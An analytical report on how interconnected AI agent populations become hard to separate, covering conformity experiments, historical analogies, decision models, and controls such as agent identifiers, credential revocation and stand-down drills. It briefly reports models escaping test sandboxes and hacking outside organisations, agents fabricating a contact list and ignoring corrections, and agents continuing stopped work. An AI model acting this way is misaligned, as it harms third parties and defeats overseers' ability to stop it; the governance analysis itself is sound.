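Chance matters less in large groups than one might expect. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a naming game without rewards, in which agents learn from the labels that other agents use. With two labels and a slight bias towards one of them, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

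P = 1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

Here *N* is the number of agents, *h* the strength of the bias, *m* the number of labels in each message, and α how far one message shifts the listener. If Γ is 0.1 in a group of eight, the favoured label wins about 52% of the time. With the same bias in a group of 800, Γ is 10 and the favoured label wins almost every time. In experiments with GPT-4o, the winning label varied between runs with eight agents, but the same label won consistently with 800.

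So early accidents can decide the outcome in a small group, while a bias that all the agents share is likely to decide it in a large one. A developer could test for that bias before deployment to help predict the outcome. But restarting a large group may produce the same convention, even if nothing remains from the first time.

Tanaka's main experiments did not include committed minorities. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a minority is added and then removed. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion on one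 topic after the removal, but on another topic even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The difference depends on how strongly the agents follow the majority, β, and how strongly they lean towards one opinion, *h*. If *m* now stands for the share of agents holding one opinion minus the share holding the other, the group settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

When β is greater than 1 and the bias *h* is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, so the group can remain on the side its members would not otherwise favour. This is possible only if the bias is below about 0.14 when β is 1.5, or below about 0.43 when β is 3.

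The agents in this experiment kept no memories, so each in effect started afresh every time it answered. The group still preserved the effect of past contact, because each agent saw what the others currently supported and conformed. In such a group, restarting agents one at a time would not remove this effect. An operator would have to change many agents at once or hide the others' opinions from each agent, and in a mixed ecosystem it may control too few agents to do either.

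In all of these experiments, each group ran on a single model, many of the models are now old, and the choices had no practical consequences. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently and with biases. This matters less when researchers are studying the agents themselves, since the biases are part of what they want to measure. But the agents in these experiments chose letters, which is very different from negotiating contracts. The experiments support the claim that groups can keep a shared arrangement without anyone enforcing it, but they don't show what it would cost a firm to give one up.

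### Replacing models and changing suppliers

These arrangements may not last, because developers replace models within months and habits that depend on a particular model may disappear with it. The naming game offers some support for this. Groups running on Llama 3 kept whichever of two letters they started with, whereas groups running on Llama 3.1 immediately abandoned one of them. An operator that moved a whole group from the older model to the newer one might have ended a convention by accident. Flint and colleagues expect new models to change how easily a group's conventions can shift, though they warn that this could create new weaknesses.

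Much of what makes an arrangement hard to leave is outside the model, so it remains when a firm replaces the model. The new model can read the memories that the old one saved. The firm keeps its contracts and partners, and its staff still expect agents to do the ordering.

Common protocols make a firm less dependent on any one supplier, because it can replace one company's agents with another's and keep the same connections. But if a protocol also attracts more firms to the network, it can make each firm more dependent on the network and raise the cost of leaving. Suppose changing supplier costs a firm 5 and leaving a network of 1,000 firms costs it 90. If a common protocol cuts the cost of changing supplier to 1 but attracts another 500 firms, the cost of leaving rises to 140.

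Similarly, a shared track gauge lets a railway buy engines from any maker that builds for that gauge, but makes it expensive for the railway to switch to one its neighbours don't use.

Common protocols could still help with separation in other ways. If most traffic between agents goes through one kind of connection, an operator has fewer kinds to find and close, which lowers K in the earlier formula. A common protocol also makes it easy to reconnect. A firm that would refuse to leave for good may be willing to disconnect during an emergency if it can return within a week.

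Better agents may also make it cheaper to replace what a firm loses, for instance by writing software to do a former partner's work. The low scores in Microsoft Research's rebuilding experiment suggest that agents can't yet do this well. If they get much better at it, S(t) could fall even while the number of connections grows. That would help with services a firm can build for itself, but not with those that depend on access to other firms, such as a market with many buyers.

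### The argument for very long effects

The costs discussed so far could last for years, or for decades if agents follow the pattern of railways. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some events this century could have effects that last far longer. He replies to the objection that the effects of what people do now will eventually fade.

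MacAskill counts an effect as persistent path dependence only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. His idea of lock-in is broader than Arthur's. A feature of society is locked in once there are far fewer ways it might plausibly turn out, even if society keeps changing.

He accepts that past societies have changed constantly but denies that this shows future ones will, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He thinks societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot fix their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Outsiders and new technologies also disrupt rulers' plans. Advanced AI could weaken all of these sources of change.

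His clearest example is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, to enforce the constitution. It gives the AGI control over the military and police and stores copies of it in several places. When later versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

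MacAskill's example addresses the point that models are replaced within months. Replacing a model makes an arrangement easier to undo only if the new model can depart from it, and in the example the old model controls which departures are allowed. But the example requires an AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, and a power that can keep control long enough to set the system up. MacAskill also assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it would speed up technological development enormously. He says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, only that they are likely enough to matter.

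Ordinary connections between firms' agents meet few of these conditions. Firms can lose heavily by leaving a network, but neither MCP nor A2A stops them, and a better technology could make the network obsolete. If a permanent arrangement arose in the way MacAskill describes, it would probably come from concentrated control rather than from thousands of firms waiting for one another to act. The power in his example could order all the agents separated within a day.

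## When to keep agents apart and when to connect them

Nobody seems to have separated two large populations of agents after years of joint work, so evidence on the harm done by waiting has to come from other systems. People have tried to clear invasive species from whole regions, dismantle a network of hijacked computers, unwind a failed bank's contracts, and move a computer network to a new protocol. The results depended partly on how long people waited, and at least as much on whether anyone had authority over everything that had to change.

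### Removing invasive species

To eradicate a species from a region, people must find every member of a population that is still breeding, then keep the species from returning. Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, give three conditions that eradication requires: removal must be faster than replacement at every population density, no animals can arrive from outside, and every animal that can breed must be at risk of removal. Even then, eradication is better than continuing control only if people can detect the animals when few are left, the benefits justify the cost, and the law and the public support the campaign.

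The last animals in an eradication tend to cost the most to remove. On New Zealand's 2,943-hectare Raoul Island, hunters spent 1,000 days finding the last feral goat, and the last five goats cost $10,000 each. During the 12-year campaign, the surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the vegetation grew back, which gave them enough food to double their birth rate.

Invasive vertebrates are still easiest to eradicate on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports that 88% of 1,227 completed attempts on islands succeeded, and 82% of those on inhabited islands. These figures leave out 167 attempts after which the species came back. Counting those as failures would lower the overall rate to about 78%. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues also note that people underreport failures.

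*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) looked at 173 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, most of them on mainlands. About half succeeded. The success rate was 66.7% where the infested area was below 4,905 hectares and 32.5% where it was larger. In the larger areas, 46.6% of campaigns that began within 11 months of detection succeeded, compared with 15.2% of those that began later.

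This evidence for acting early may be weaker than it looks, because the team's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns, *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, found that only the extent of the infestation, not reaction time, predicted the outcome. Delay may therefore matter mainly because it gives a species time to spread. If so, a population that stays put would not get much harder to remove.

Area also predicts cost. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 15 large campaigns, of which 12 succeeded. Once the area was known, also knowing the number of animals removed did little to improve estimates of the effort involved. Doubling the area reduced the cost per square kilometre by about 10%, so the total cost rose by about 80%.

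The largest successful campaign for which Robertson and colleagues have figures on effort was against the coypu, a South American rodent, in eastern England. Between 1981 and 1989, trappers removed 34,822 animals from 19,210 square kilometres. This took 192 trapper-years, or about $10 million to $38 million at their range of $50,000 to $200,000 per trapper-year. A campaign against American mink in the 1960s failed. It used only 77 trapper-years for an area almost ten times as large, while mink farms continued to operate and more animals could escape.

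Owning land does not always give the owner enough authority to control the animals on it. The US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, until an animal welfare group sued. According to Bomford and O'Brien, the Navy then had to use non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

### Emotet's takedown and return

Emotet was malicious software that spread by email and gave its operators control of the computers it infected. They rented this access to other criminals, who could then install their own software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021 and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Cleaning up a single incident cost American state and local governments up to $1 million.

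Authorities from eight countries took over the Emotet malware's servers in January 2021, nearly seven years after its discovery. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers around the world, and DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that the investigation took two years. The police put their own file on the servers, and infected computers downloaded it in a routine Emotet update. This cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed.

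On 25 April, German police used the same route to uninstall Emotet itself, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that Emotet was back by November because TrickBot, another criminal network, was installing new copies of it on computers that TrickBot had infected earlier. Emotet had spread TrickBot for years, so it may have put TrickBot on some of these computers in the first place.

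The operation still achieved a lot. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022) recorded about 130,000 infected computers in March 2022, or 8% of the earlier figure, although the two counts probably used different methods. The network was able to restart because the police had full control of it but no control over a neighbouring network, which was enough to revive it.

### Lehman Brothers' derivatives

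When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it was a party to 6,355 derivatives contracts, according to a report by the bankrupt estate cited in Summe (2011). The value of a derivative depends on something else, such as an interest rate or another company's debt, and one contract can cover many trades. The bank had 209 registered subsidiaries. Creditors claimed more than $1 trillion in the United States alone, and the proceedings involved over eighty legal jurisdictions (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014, *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*).

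Ending the contracts was much easier than working out who owed what. US bankruptcy law freezes most claims on a failed firm but lets the other party to a derivative terminate it. Fleming and Sarkar describe the settlement as long and complex, with different processes for different groups of creditors. The bankruptcy court confirmed a plan for paying creditors only in December 2011, more than three years after the failure. Creditors recovered about 28% of what they were owed, less than creditors of comparable firms had usually received.

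Lehman was insolvent, so some of that loss would have occurred however well the bank had prepared. But Fleming and Sarkar also think poor planning before the bankruptcy may have substantially reduced what was left. No single court had authority over the whole bank, and nobody had planned beforehand how to separate its parts.

### The ARPANET's change of protocol

The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, had to replace its original protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. Jon Postel set out the timetable in *NCP/TCP transition plan* (1981). Each organisation with a host computer had to begin work by 1 January 1982 and finish within a year. In the meantime, some computers would run both protocols and relay traffic between those that ran only one.

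The Defense Department could enforce the switch because any host that failed to make it would lose access to the network (Internet Society, 2016). Messages from Carnegie Mellon University in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* warned users that the network would turn off NCP for about four hours around 1 October 1982. In this rehearsal, an organisation that had not prepared would find out what stopped working while it still had three months to fix it.

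The change was more gradual than the deadline's reputation suggests. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, reads the progress reports as showing that it ran from early 1982 to mid-1983. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer writes that some users asked for more time and the agency in charge cut off NCP anyway, but BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority* describes temporary exceptions with expiry dates. Both could be true if the agency kept the general deadline and let a few hosts miss it. The total cost is hard to establish because each organisation did its own conversion.

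This changed how the hosts connected rather than separating them, but it required the same kind of joint action as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. The network already mattered to its users, and a trade newspaper had raised concerns in 1981 about massive disruption. The change worked, but the network had only a few hundred hosts, there was a year's notice, and a single funder controlled access.

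### What carries over to agents

The conditions for eradication apply almost unchanged to a harmful population of agents, such as one that uses stolen credentials to start more agents. Somebody has to stop agents faster than new ones start, prevent others from arriving, and be able to reach every agent that can start more. A company can meet all three conditions on its own machines. It can turn the machines off, so its last agent need not be harder to stop than its first. In a mixed ecosystem, nobody can reach every machine, and any operator can start more agents the next day.

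Separation is a more modest goal than eradication, because both populations survive. But like a fence, it needs maintenance. Fences around cleared areas are expensive and may fail at any time, according to Bomford and O'Brien. An operator that separates two active populations would similarly have to keep checking for new channels between them.

The link between area and cost suggests that the number of systems agents can write to may predict the cost of separating them better than the number of agents does. I would treat this as a guess to test, because trappers have to visit every part of a region, whereas software can search many systems at once.

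The timescales for animals don't apply to AI agents. Goats on Raoul Island took years to adapt to hunters, but OpenAI's agents were using a new message board about a day after their tests resumed. But AI agents, unlike animals, have operators who can switch them off. Emotet's operators were criminals who wanted to keep their network, whereas most firms would presumably cooperate in separating a harmful population if it didn't cost them too much.

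Lehman is the closest match for reliance, but it is the worst match for timing because its counterparties all had to replace their contracts at once, during a financial crisis. A firm that leaves a network of agents can usually choose the date, but if an attack is the reason for leaving, many firms may want to leave in the same week.

### Choosing before the danger is known

Because of the Collingridge dilemma, a firm usually can't know which connections will turn out badly in time to avoid them. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time people know what harm a technology does, it has become part of so much else that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after they are in wide use, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

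The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) had already studied the related problem of whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone and its value is uncertain. If people will learn more later, preserving the area has an extra value, known as option value, because they can still decide to develop it. Even someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average outcomes should take this value into account. Claude Henry (1974) showed that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages makes irreversible decisions look better than they are.

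A two-period example shows when this is a reason to keep agents apart. Connecting its agents brings a firm 10 per period if the connection is safe. There is a 20% chance that it proves harmful in the second period. The firm can then bear a harm of 60 or pay C to undo the connection, and it chooses whichever is less. The expected value of connecting now is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × min(C, 60) = 18 − 0.2 min(C, 60)

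If the firm waits one period and can learn by then whether the connection is dangerous, it gives up the first 10 and connects only if the connection is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the connection can be undone, waiting is better only when C is above 50, and with C at 20, connecting now is worth 14. If the connection can never be undone, connecting now with C at 20 is still worth 6, only 2 less than waiting.

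If the firm can't learn anything without connecting, it gains nothing by waiting. It gets 0 if it never connects. If it connects later, it takes the same risk as it would have at the start and has lost the first period's 10. So delay makes sense only if reversing the connection is expensive and the firm can learn something while it waits.

Tests on isolated agents will usually reveal some dangers and miss others. If *q* is the chance that they reveal a danger that exists, and they raise no false alarms, then waiting is better when

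q × min(C, 60) > 50

The tests have to catch at least five in six dangers if C is 60 or more, and ten in eleven if C is 55.

That is a demanding standard, and it depends on two numbers that people could reasonably dispute, the length of the wait and the size of the harm. If testing takes a tenth of a period instead of a whole one, the 50 in the condition falls to 5, and tests that catch only half the dangers would justify waiting whenever C is above 10. If the harm is 300 instead of 60, and undoing the connection costs 200, connecting now is worth −22, so the firm should stay disconnected even if it can learn nothing by waiting.

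People who disagree about connecting agents may therefore disagree about different things. Someone who expects they can end the runs and restore a backup is in effect assuming a low *C*, while someone who thinks the important dangers appear only when agents meet is assuming a low *q*. Both would connect early, but different evidence would change their minds. A firm may also not count harm to third parties, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's case, and then it will connect too soon from everyone else's point of view.

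### The dispute over isolated testing

In August 2026, it became a practical question how much isolated tests can teach, because models from at least three companies had reached the open internet during tests and broken into real organisations. Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some experts think air-gapped testing, on machines with no connection to any outside network, may be essential for the models that are best at hacking. Ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough, since OpenAI's agents had got past them.

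Others wanted to give test environments controlled access to the internet. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argued that measuring what a model can do requires conditions as close as possible to those of a real threat. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular has an interest in the question, since its own configuration errors had let models reach the internet.

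Past testing of AI models on the internet doesn't make further testing harmless. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that "the damage is done" because companies are already testing models this way, intentionally or not, but that is a poor reason to allow more of it. TNW also quotes Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, who says there may be victims nobody knows about. If there are, the full harm from this testing is unknown.

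The incidents provide little evidence about how well air-gapped testing works, because they were failures of partial isolation. OpenAI's agents could reach a package store, and Irregular's environments had a connection they weren't supposed to have.

Lahav's argument about realism is stronger, but its strength depends on what the test is for. An isolated laboratory can contain copies of ordinary servers and many agents. Anthropic's rewriting experiment needed only four virtual machines to show that agents would obstruct one another and then agree on a truce. Researchers would find it much harder to reproduce a market full of other companies' agents, whose instructions they don't know and whose operators keep changing them. For a company deciding whether to connect to such a market, *q* could be low even if its isolated tests measure hacking ability very well.

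OpenAI responded with plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely as they use online tools. It aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). In the example, this affects C. If a connection becomes harder to undo the more it is used, C depends on when the firm discovers the danger, so discovering it sooner has much the same effect as making the connection easier to undo. But an alert that arrives after 30 minutes is too late to prevent a break-in that takes 20 minutes.

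### Delay, staged connection and a prepared exit

Besides connecting all its agents or none, a firm could connect a tenth of them first and the rest in the second period if nothing goes wrong. It could also connect them all but spend something at the start to make the connection easier to undo. The table gives the expected value of each choice in the original example, with a harm of 60, assuming that a connection one-tenth the size brings a tenth of the benefit and costs a tenth as much to undo.

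| Choice | C = 30 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect all agents now | 12 | 6 |
| Wait; isolated tests reveal every danger | 8 | 8 |
| Wait; isolated tests reveal half of dangers | 5 | 2 |
| Connect a tenth first; this reveals every danger | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Connect a tenth first; this reveals half of dangers | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Connect all now; spend 3 to reduce C to 20 | 11 | 11 |

If both are equally likely to reveal a danger, connecting a tenth of the agents is worth about as much as waiting. They differ in which dangers they can reveal. Connecting a small share of the agents can expose the firm to other companies' agents, which an isolated test can't do. An isolated test can include more agents than the firm would risk connecting, which matters if the danger appears only above a critical population size. Population pacing, in which a laboratory tests gradually larger groups, addresses dangers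 that depend on population size but not those that come from contact with other companies' agents.

Small connections may also be harder to undo than their size suggests. A password leaked by one agent is as compromised as one leaked by many. Repeated small arrivals can also bring back a problem that seemed to be gone. Bomford and O'Brien mention that California had "eradicated" the oriental fruit fly 15 times. If undoing the small connection cost as much as undoing the full one, connecting a tenth first would be worth −3 with C at 60, even if it revealed every danger.

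Preparing an exit helps most when reversal would otherwise be expensive. The firm needs the exit only one time in five, so the preparation is worth buying if it costs less than a fifth of the amount it takes off min(C, 60). If C is already 30, for example, spending 3 to reduce it to 20 saves only 2 on average, so the firm does better without the preparation.

A firm could prepare to separate its agents from a partner's by recording where each memory came from, keeping a copy of the model from before the contact, and maintaining a second way to place orders. It might also need a contract that requires its partners to delete shared records. The firm can do most of this alone, but a partner with many other customers may refuse the contract. The best time to ask for it is before connecting the agents, while the partner still wants the firm's business.

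An exit also has to work when it is needed. Staff forget how to place orders by hand, backups go out of date, and a substitute supplier may start to rely on the same network. The ARPANET's four-hour shutdown is a short test that a firm could copy. Repeating it every few months would show the firm whether its exit still works. It would also help the firm estimate C, the number that matters most to the choice, which nobody has measured for most connections between agents.

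## Identifying, stopping and reversing agents already in use

A firm that has rehearsed its exit well can disconnect its own agents, but it still has to deal with what they have done and with other firms' agents that are acting on it. Someone has to identify the agents that took part, stop them, and undo as much as possible. Firms already have tools for much of this inside their own systems, but many of the tools that would work between firms are still proposals.

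### An incident across three firms

In a hypothetical incident, a weather service swaps two digits at 9:00 and forecasts a week of 41°C instead of 14°C. A supermarket's agent reads the forecast and orders $40,000 of water from a bottling company. The bottler's agent accepts the order and books a haulier for $6,000, and the haulier's agent hires ten trucks from a rental company for $4,000. All of this takes 15 minutes. At 10:30 a buyer at the supermarket notices that the order is a mistake.

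The supermarket and the bottler trade on an online marketplace that registers every agent. The haulier has not registered its agent anywhere. A dispatcher runs it under his own password, and it hires trucks through the rental company's ordinary website.

The later agents have little reason to object, since each receives a genuine order from a real customer. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of agents in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. Later agents in that chain corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

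The incident spans all three governance tiers that Reid and colleagues describe, each with different grounds for trust. Under singular governance, the supermarket can trust its own agents because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, it can trust the bottler's agent to some extent because the marketplace sets terms for both. The rental company and the haulier's agent share no rules about agents, so the rental company would have to check any claim itself. The supermarket never chose to deal with an unregistered agent, but the bottler's booking connected it to one.

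Reid and colleagues find that four practices become harder when agents interact. Attribution means working out which agent and which person caused an outcome, but the evidence is spread over many records. Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts with somebody's permission, which is harder when permissions pass from one agent to another. Oversight means watching agents closely enough to intervene, but agents act faster than people can review their actions. Evaluation means testing whether a system is fit for its purpose, and agents that pass their tests alone may fail together.

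For agents that cross organisational boundaries, they suggest two sorts of control. Firms can agree on some by contract, such as joint tests, an incident response plan and a procedure for disputes, and build others into the systems they share, such as common identifiers, logs that reveal tampering, and monitoring of all the agents together. Even a shared order form needs agreed definitions. In one of their examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same form as 18 crates for 3 July. They present these controls as options that could work in principle, and leave each firm to weigh the costs.

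### Identifying the agents and their operators

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems for identifying agents, shaping their interactions and responding to harm. An agent identifier would be a unique code for one running copy of an agent. If an agent starts others to help with a task, their identifiers could also record which agent started them.

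Existing tools can only partly identify agents. A website can give an agent an access token, a digital key that marks its requests, but the token works only on that website, so it can't show that the same agent is active elsewhere. Network addresses are unreliable identifiers because they change and several users may share one.

An identifier is more useful if it leads to somebody who can answer for the agent. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding. It involves checking a person's or company's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

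In the incident, the marketplace can identify two of the agents and their operators within minutes. The bottler knows which haulier it booked, but not that an agent hired the trucks. The rental company's records contain only the dispatcher's account. Even the haulier may be unable to tell the agent's bookings from the dispatcher's. The haulier could have given the agent its own account and a named owner without anyone else's cooperation. Reid and colleagues advise firms to do this for each agent, and they note that mature standards for it already exist.

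Certification adds claims about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. The bottler might have learned from a certificate that the supermarket's agent could place very large orders without approval. The certificate would not have shown that the forecast was false. Claims about an agent's behaviour can also go out of date as the agent keeps running.

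Certifiers can also be bad at their job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because the certificate appealed most to websites that struggled to earn trust in other ways.

### Reconstructing what happened

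Once the firms know which agents took part, they need logs to find out why each one acted. The supermarket's log should show that its agent read the forecast shortly before ordering, and the bottler's log should show that its agent was responding to the order. The firms need common identifiers to join these records, and some assurance that nobody has altered the logs. Each firm can sign its entries cryptographically. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves that the firm committed itself to the record, but not that the event happened.

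A group of firms might still fail to find the cause because records are missing, because the decisive step is hard to find among thousands of others, or because there was no decisive step and the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better logs help with missing records and may help with the search, but they can't identify a decisive step if there wasn't one.

Because the haulier's records are missing, it is unclear why its agent hired ten trucks when the bottler's booking needed only six. The agent may have made an arithmetical mistake, or it may have read the same false forecast and expected more business. If it read the forecast, cancelling the bottler's booking won't stop it from hiring more trucks for a heatwave that isn't coming.

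The haulier may also have good reasons to keep its logs private, since they contain other customers' bookings and perhaps drivers' movements. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report a workshop where 30 experts discussed how the logging that makes agents accountable can itself become surveillance. One research direction they suggest is selective disclosure, which would let the haulier release only the entries that bear on the ten trucks. The other firms would then need a way to check that it had left out nothing relevant.

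### How widely firms use agent identifiers

Card payments are among the more advanced uses of agent identification. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe have launched similar systems. These systems cover only the payment, so they would help identify the supermarket's agent if it paid through one of them, but they wouldn't show what it had read beforehand.

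General identifiers that work across the internet are less advanced. The technical standards are mature, but as of August 2026 no widely trusted organisation issued agent credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where Let's Encrypt made encrypted connections almost universal by issuing free certificates automatically. A company that hosts agents can issue identifiers to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and nobody can require people who run agents on their own computers to take part. Competing companies may also adopt incompatible standards.

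An agent's identifier may be of little use if it isn't tied to a responsible person. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or almost 90 agents per person. Blocking an agent barely delays someone who can register a new one in a minute. Identity binding would let a platform block the person, but it would disadvantage people with good reasons to remain anonymous.

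Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers do little for the first firm to adopt them, whereas tools for reviewing and undoing an agent's actions are useful immediately. A firm therefore has a reason to build those tools first.

### Withdrawing access and shutting agents down

At 10:30, the supermarket can withdraw its agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access). The withdrawal takes effect quickly only if other systems recheck the credentials before each important action. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit.

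Withdrawing a credential is harder between firms. If anyone can verify a credential without contacting its issuer, the issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that the credential is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours and its owner decides to withdraw it at a random moment, it stays valid for another 12 hours on average. A 15-minute lifetime reduces the average to seven and a half minutes, but the agent has to renew the credential 96 times a day, and a failure at the issuer would soon stop every agent that depends on that issuer.

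The marketplace can block the agents at its gateway, the system that their requests have to pass through, without needing access to their software. Chan and colleagues propose that online services build separate channels for agents, so that a service could close the agents' channel in an emergency and keep the one for people open. This would not help much here, because the haulier's agent uses the human channel and the rental company can't easily tell its requests from a person's. The company could block the dispatcher's account, but then the dispatcher couldn't hire trucks either.

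An operator can also shut down the agent. If the agent has started other agents, they may keep running after it stops, with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop signal pass from each agent to those it started. As a safeguard, operators can give every agent a time limit and cap the number that can run at once. Withdrawing credentials and shutting down an agent are worth doing together, because an agent without its credentials may look for another way to get access, and a copy that survives the shutdown may still have working credentials.

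A restarted agent may repeat its mistake if the false forecast is still available to it, and some agents persist even after a correction. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in 2025. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The firms in the incident should therefore correct the forecast, clear it from their agents' memories, and only then let the agents order again.

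The three orders took 15 minutes, and the buyer noticed 75 minutes later, so stopping the agents could prevent further orders but not the original chain. An automatic limit could have taken effect in time, such as holding any order more than three times the usual size until a person approves it. This would also delay orders during a real heatwave, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are hard to set.

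### Who holds each switch

| Switch | Who controls it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket agent's credentials | Supermarket | New orders by that agent | The bottler's work on the existing order |
| Accounts on the marketplace | Marketplace | Trading there by both registered agents | Bookings made elsewhere |
| Bottler's agent | Bottler | New haulage bookings by that agent | The existing booking |
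| Dispatcher's rental account | Rental company | Truck hire through that account by the agent or the dispatcher | Hire from other companies |
| Haulier's agent | Haulier | New bookings by that agent | The trucks it has already hired |
| Weather forecast | Weather service | New decisions based on the error | Decisions already taken |

Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective human oversight needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, authority to act, and procedures to follow. In the incident, nobody has all four for the whole chain. The supermarket knows the order is a mistake but can't stop the bottler's agent. The marketplace can stop both registered agents, but the order looks to it like any other large one.

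The marketplace's rules could let a firm that discovers an error ask the marketplace to freeze every order that depends on it for two hours. The firm would have to pay for any losses if its report turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, firms could use false reports to stop their rivals.

No arrangement exists for halting agents across marketplaces. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to agree on how to do this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for doing so. Unless legislation settles this, an operator might reasonably hesitate to stop thousands of agents on a suspicion.

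### When stopping causes harm

A stop order can hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. Suppose the haulier's agent also plans deliveries of chilled medicines to pharmacies. If the haulier switches it off at 10:30, the drivers may have no routes for the afternoon. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, for instance if an agent has taken a payment but not yet recorded what it was for.

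If switching off a haulier's agent costs $2,000 an hour in late deliveries, while leaving it on is expected to cost $500 an hour in mistaken bookings, a full stop does more harm than good. Blocking only new truck hire would avoid most of both costs. But this requires separate permissions for hiring trucks and planning routes, and the agent uses one password for everything. So how selectively a firm can stop its agents can depend on how it set up their accounts long before an incident.

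If a haulier's route-planning agent is stealing passwords or attacking another company, stopping it may be worth a day of late deliveries, since an hour of that activity could cost far more. The haulier would then need a person who can plan the routes by hand.

### Checking that a group of agents has stopped

An operator can send a stop order and still be wrong about whether its agents have stopped, as OpenAI apparently was after the attack on Hugging Face.

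Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer access its systems. The drill has to include the agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together. For example, one agent might stop as ordered while another takes over its unfinished task.

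The drill has to test more than the agent's reply. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a convincing instruction to stop is of little use if the AI can keep using its tools. An organisation could test compliance and the cutoff separately. It could tell the agents to stop without cutting their access, to see whether they comply, and on another day cut their access without telling them, to see whether the cutoff works. For some time after each test, it should check for scheduled jobs, helpers that are still running and new entries in shared files.

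A drill could also test whether people notice that something is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the work that people review and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The supermarket could feed its agent a false forecast in a test system and time how long the buyer takes to react. In the incident, this delay was five times as long as the time the agents needed to place their orders.

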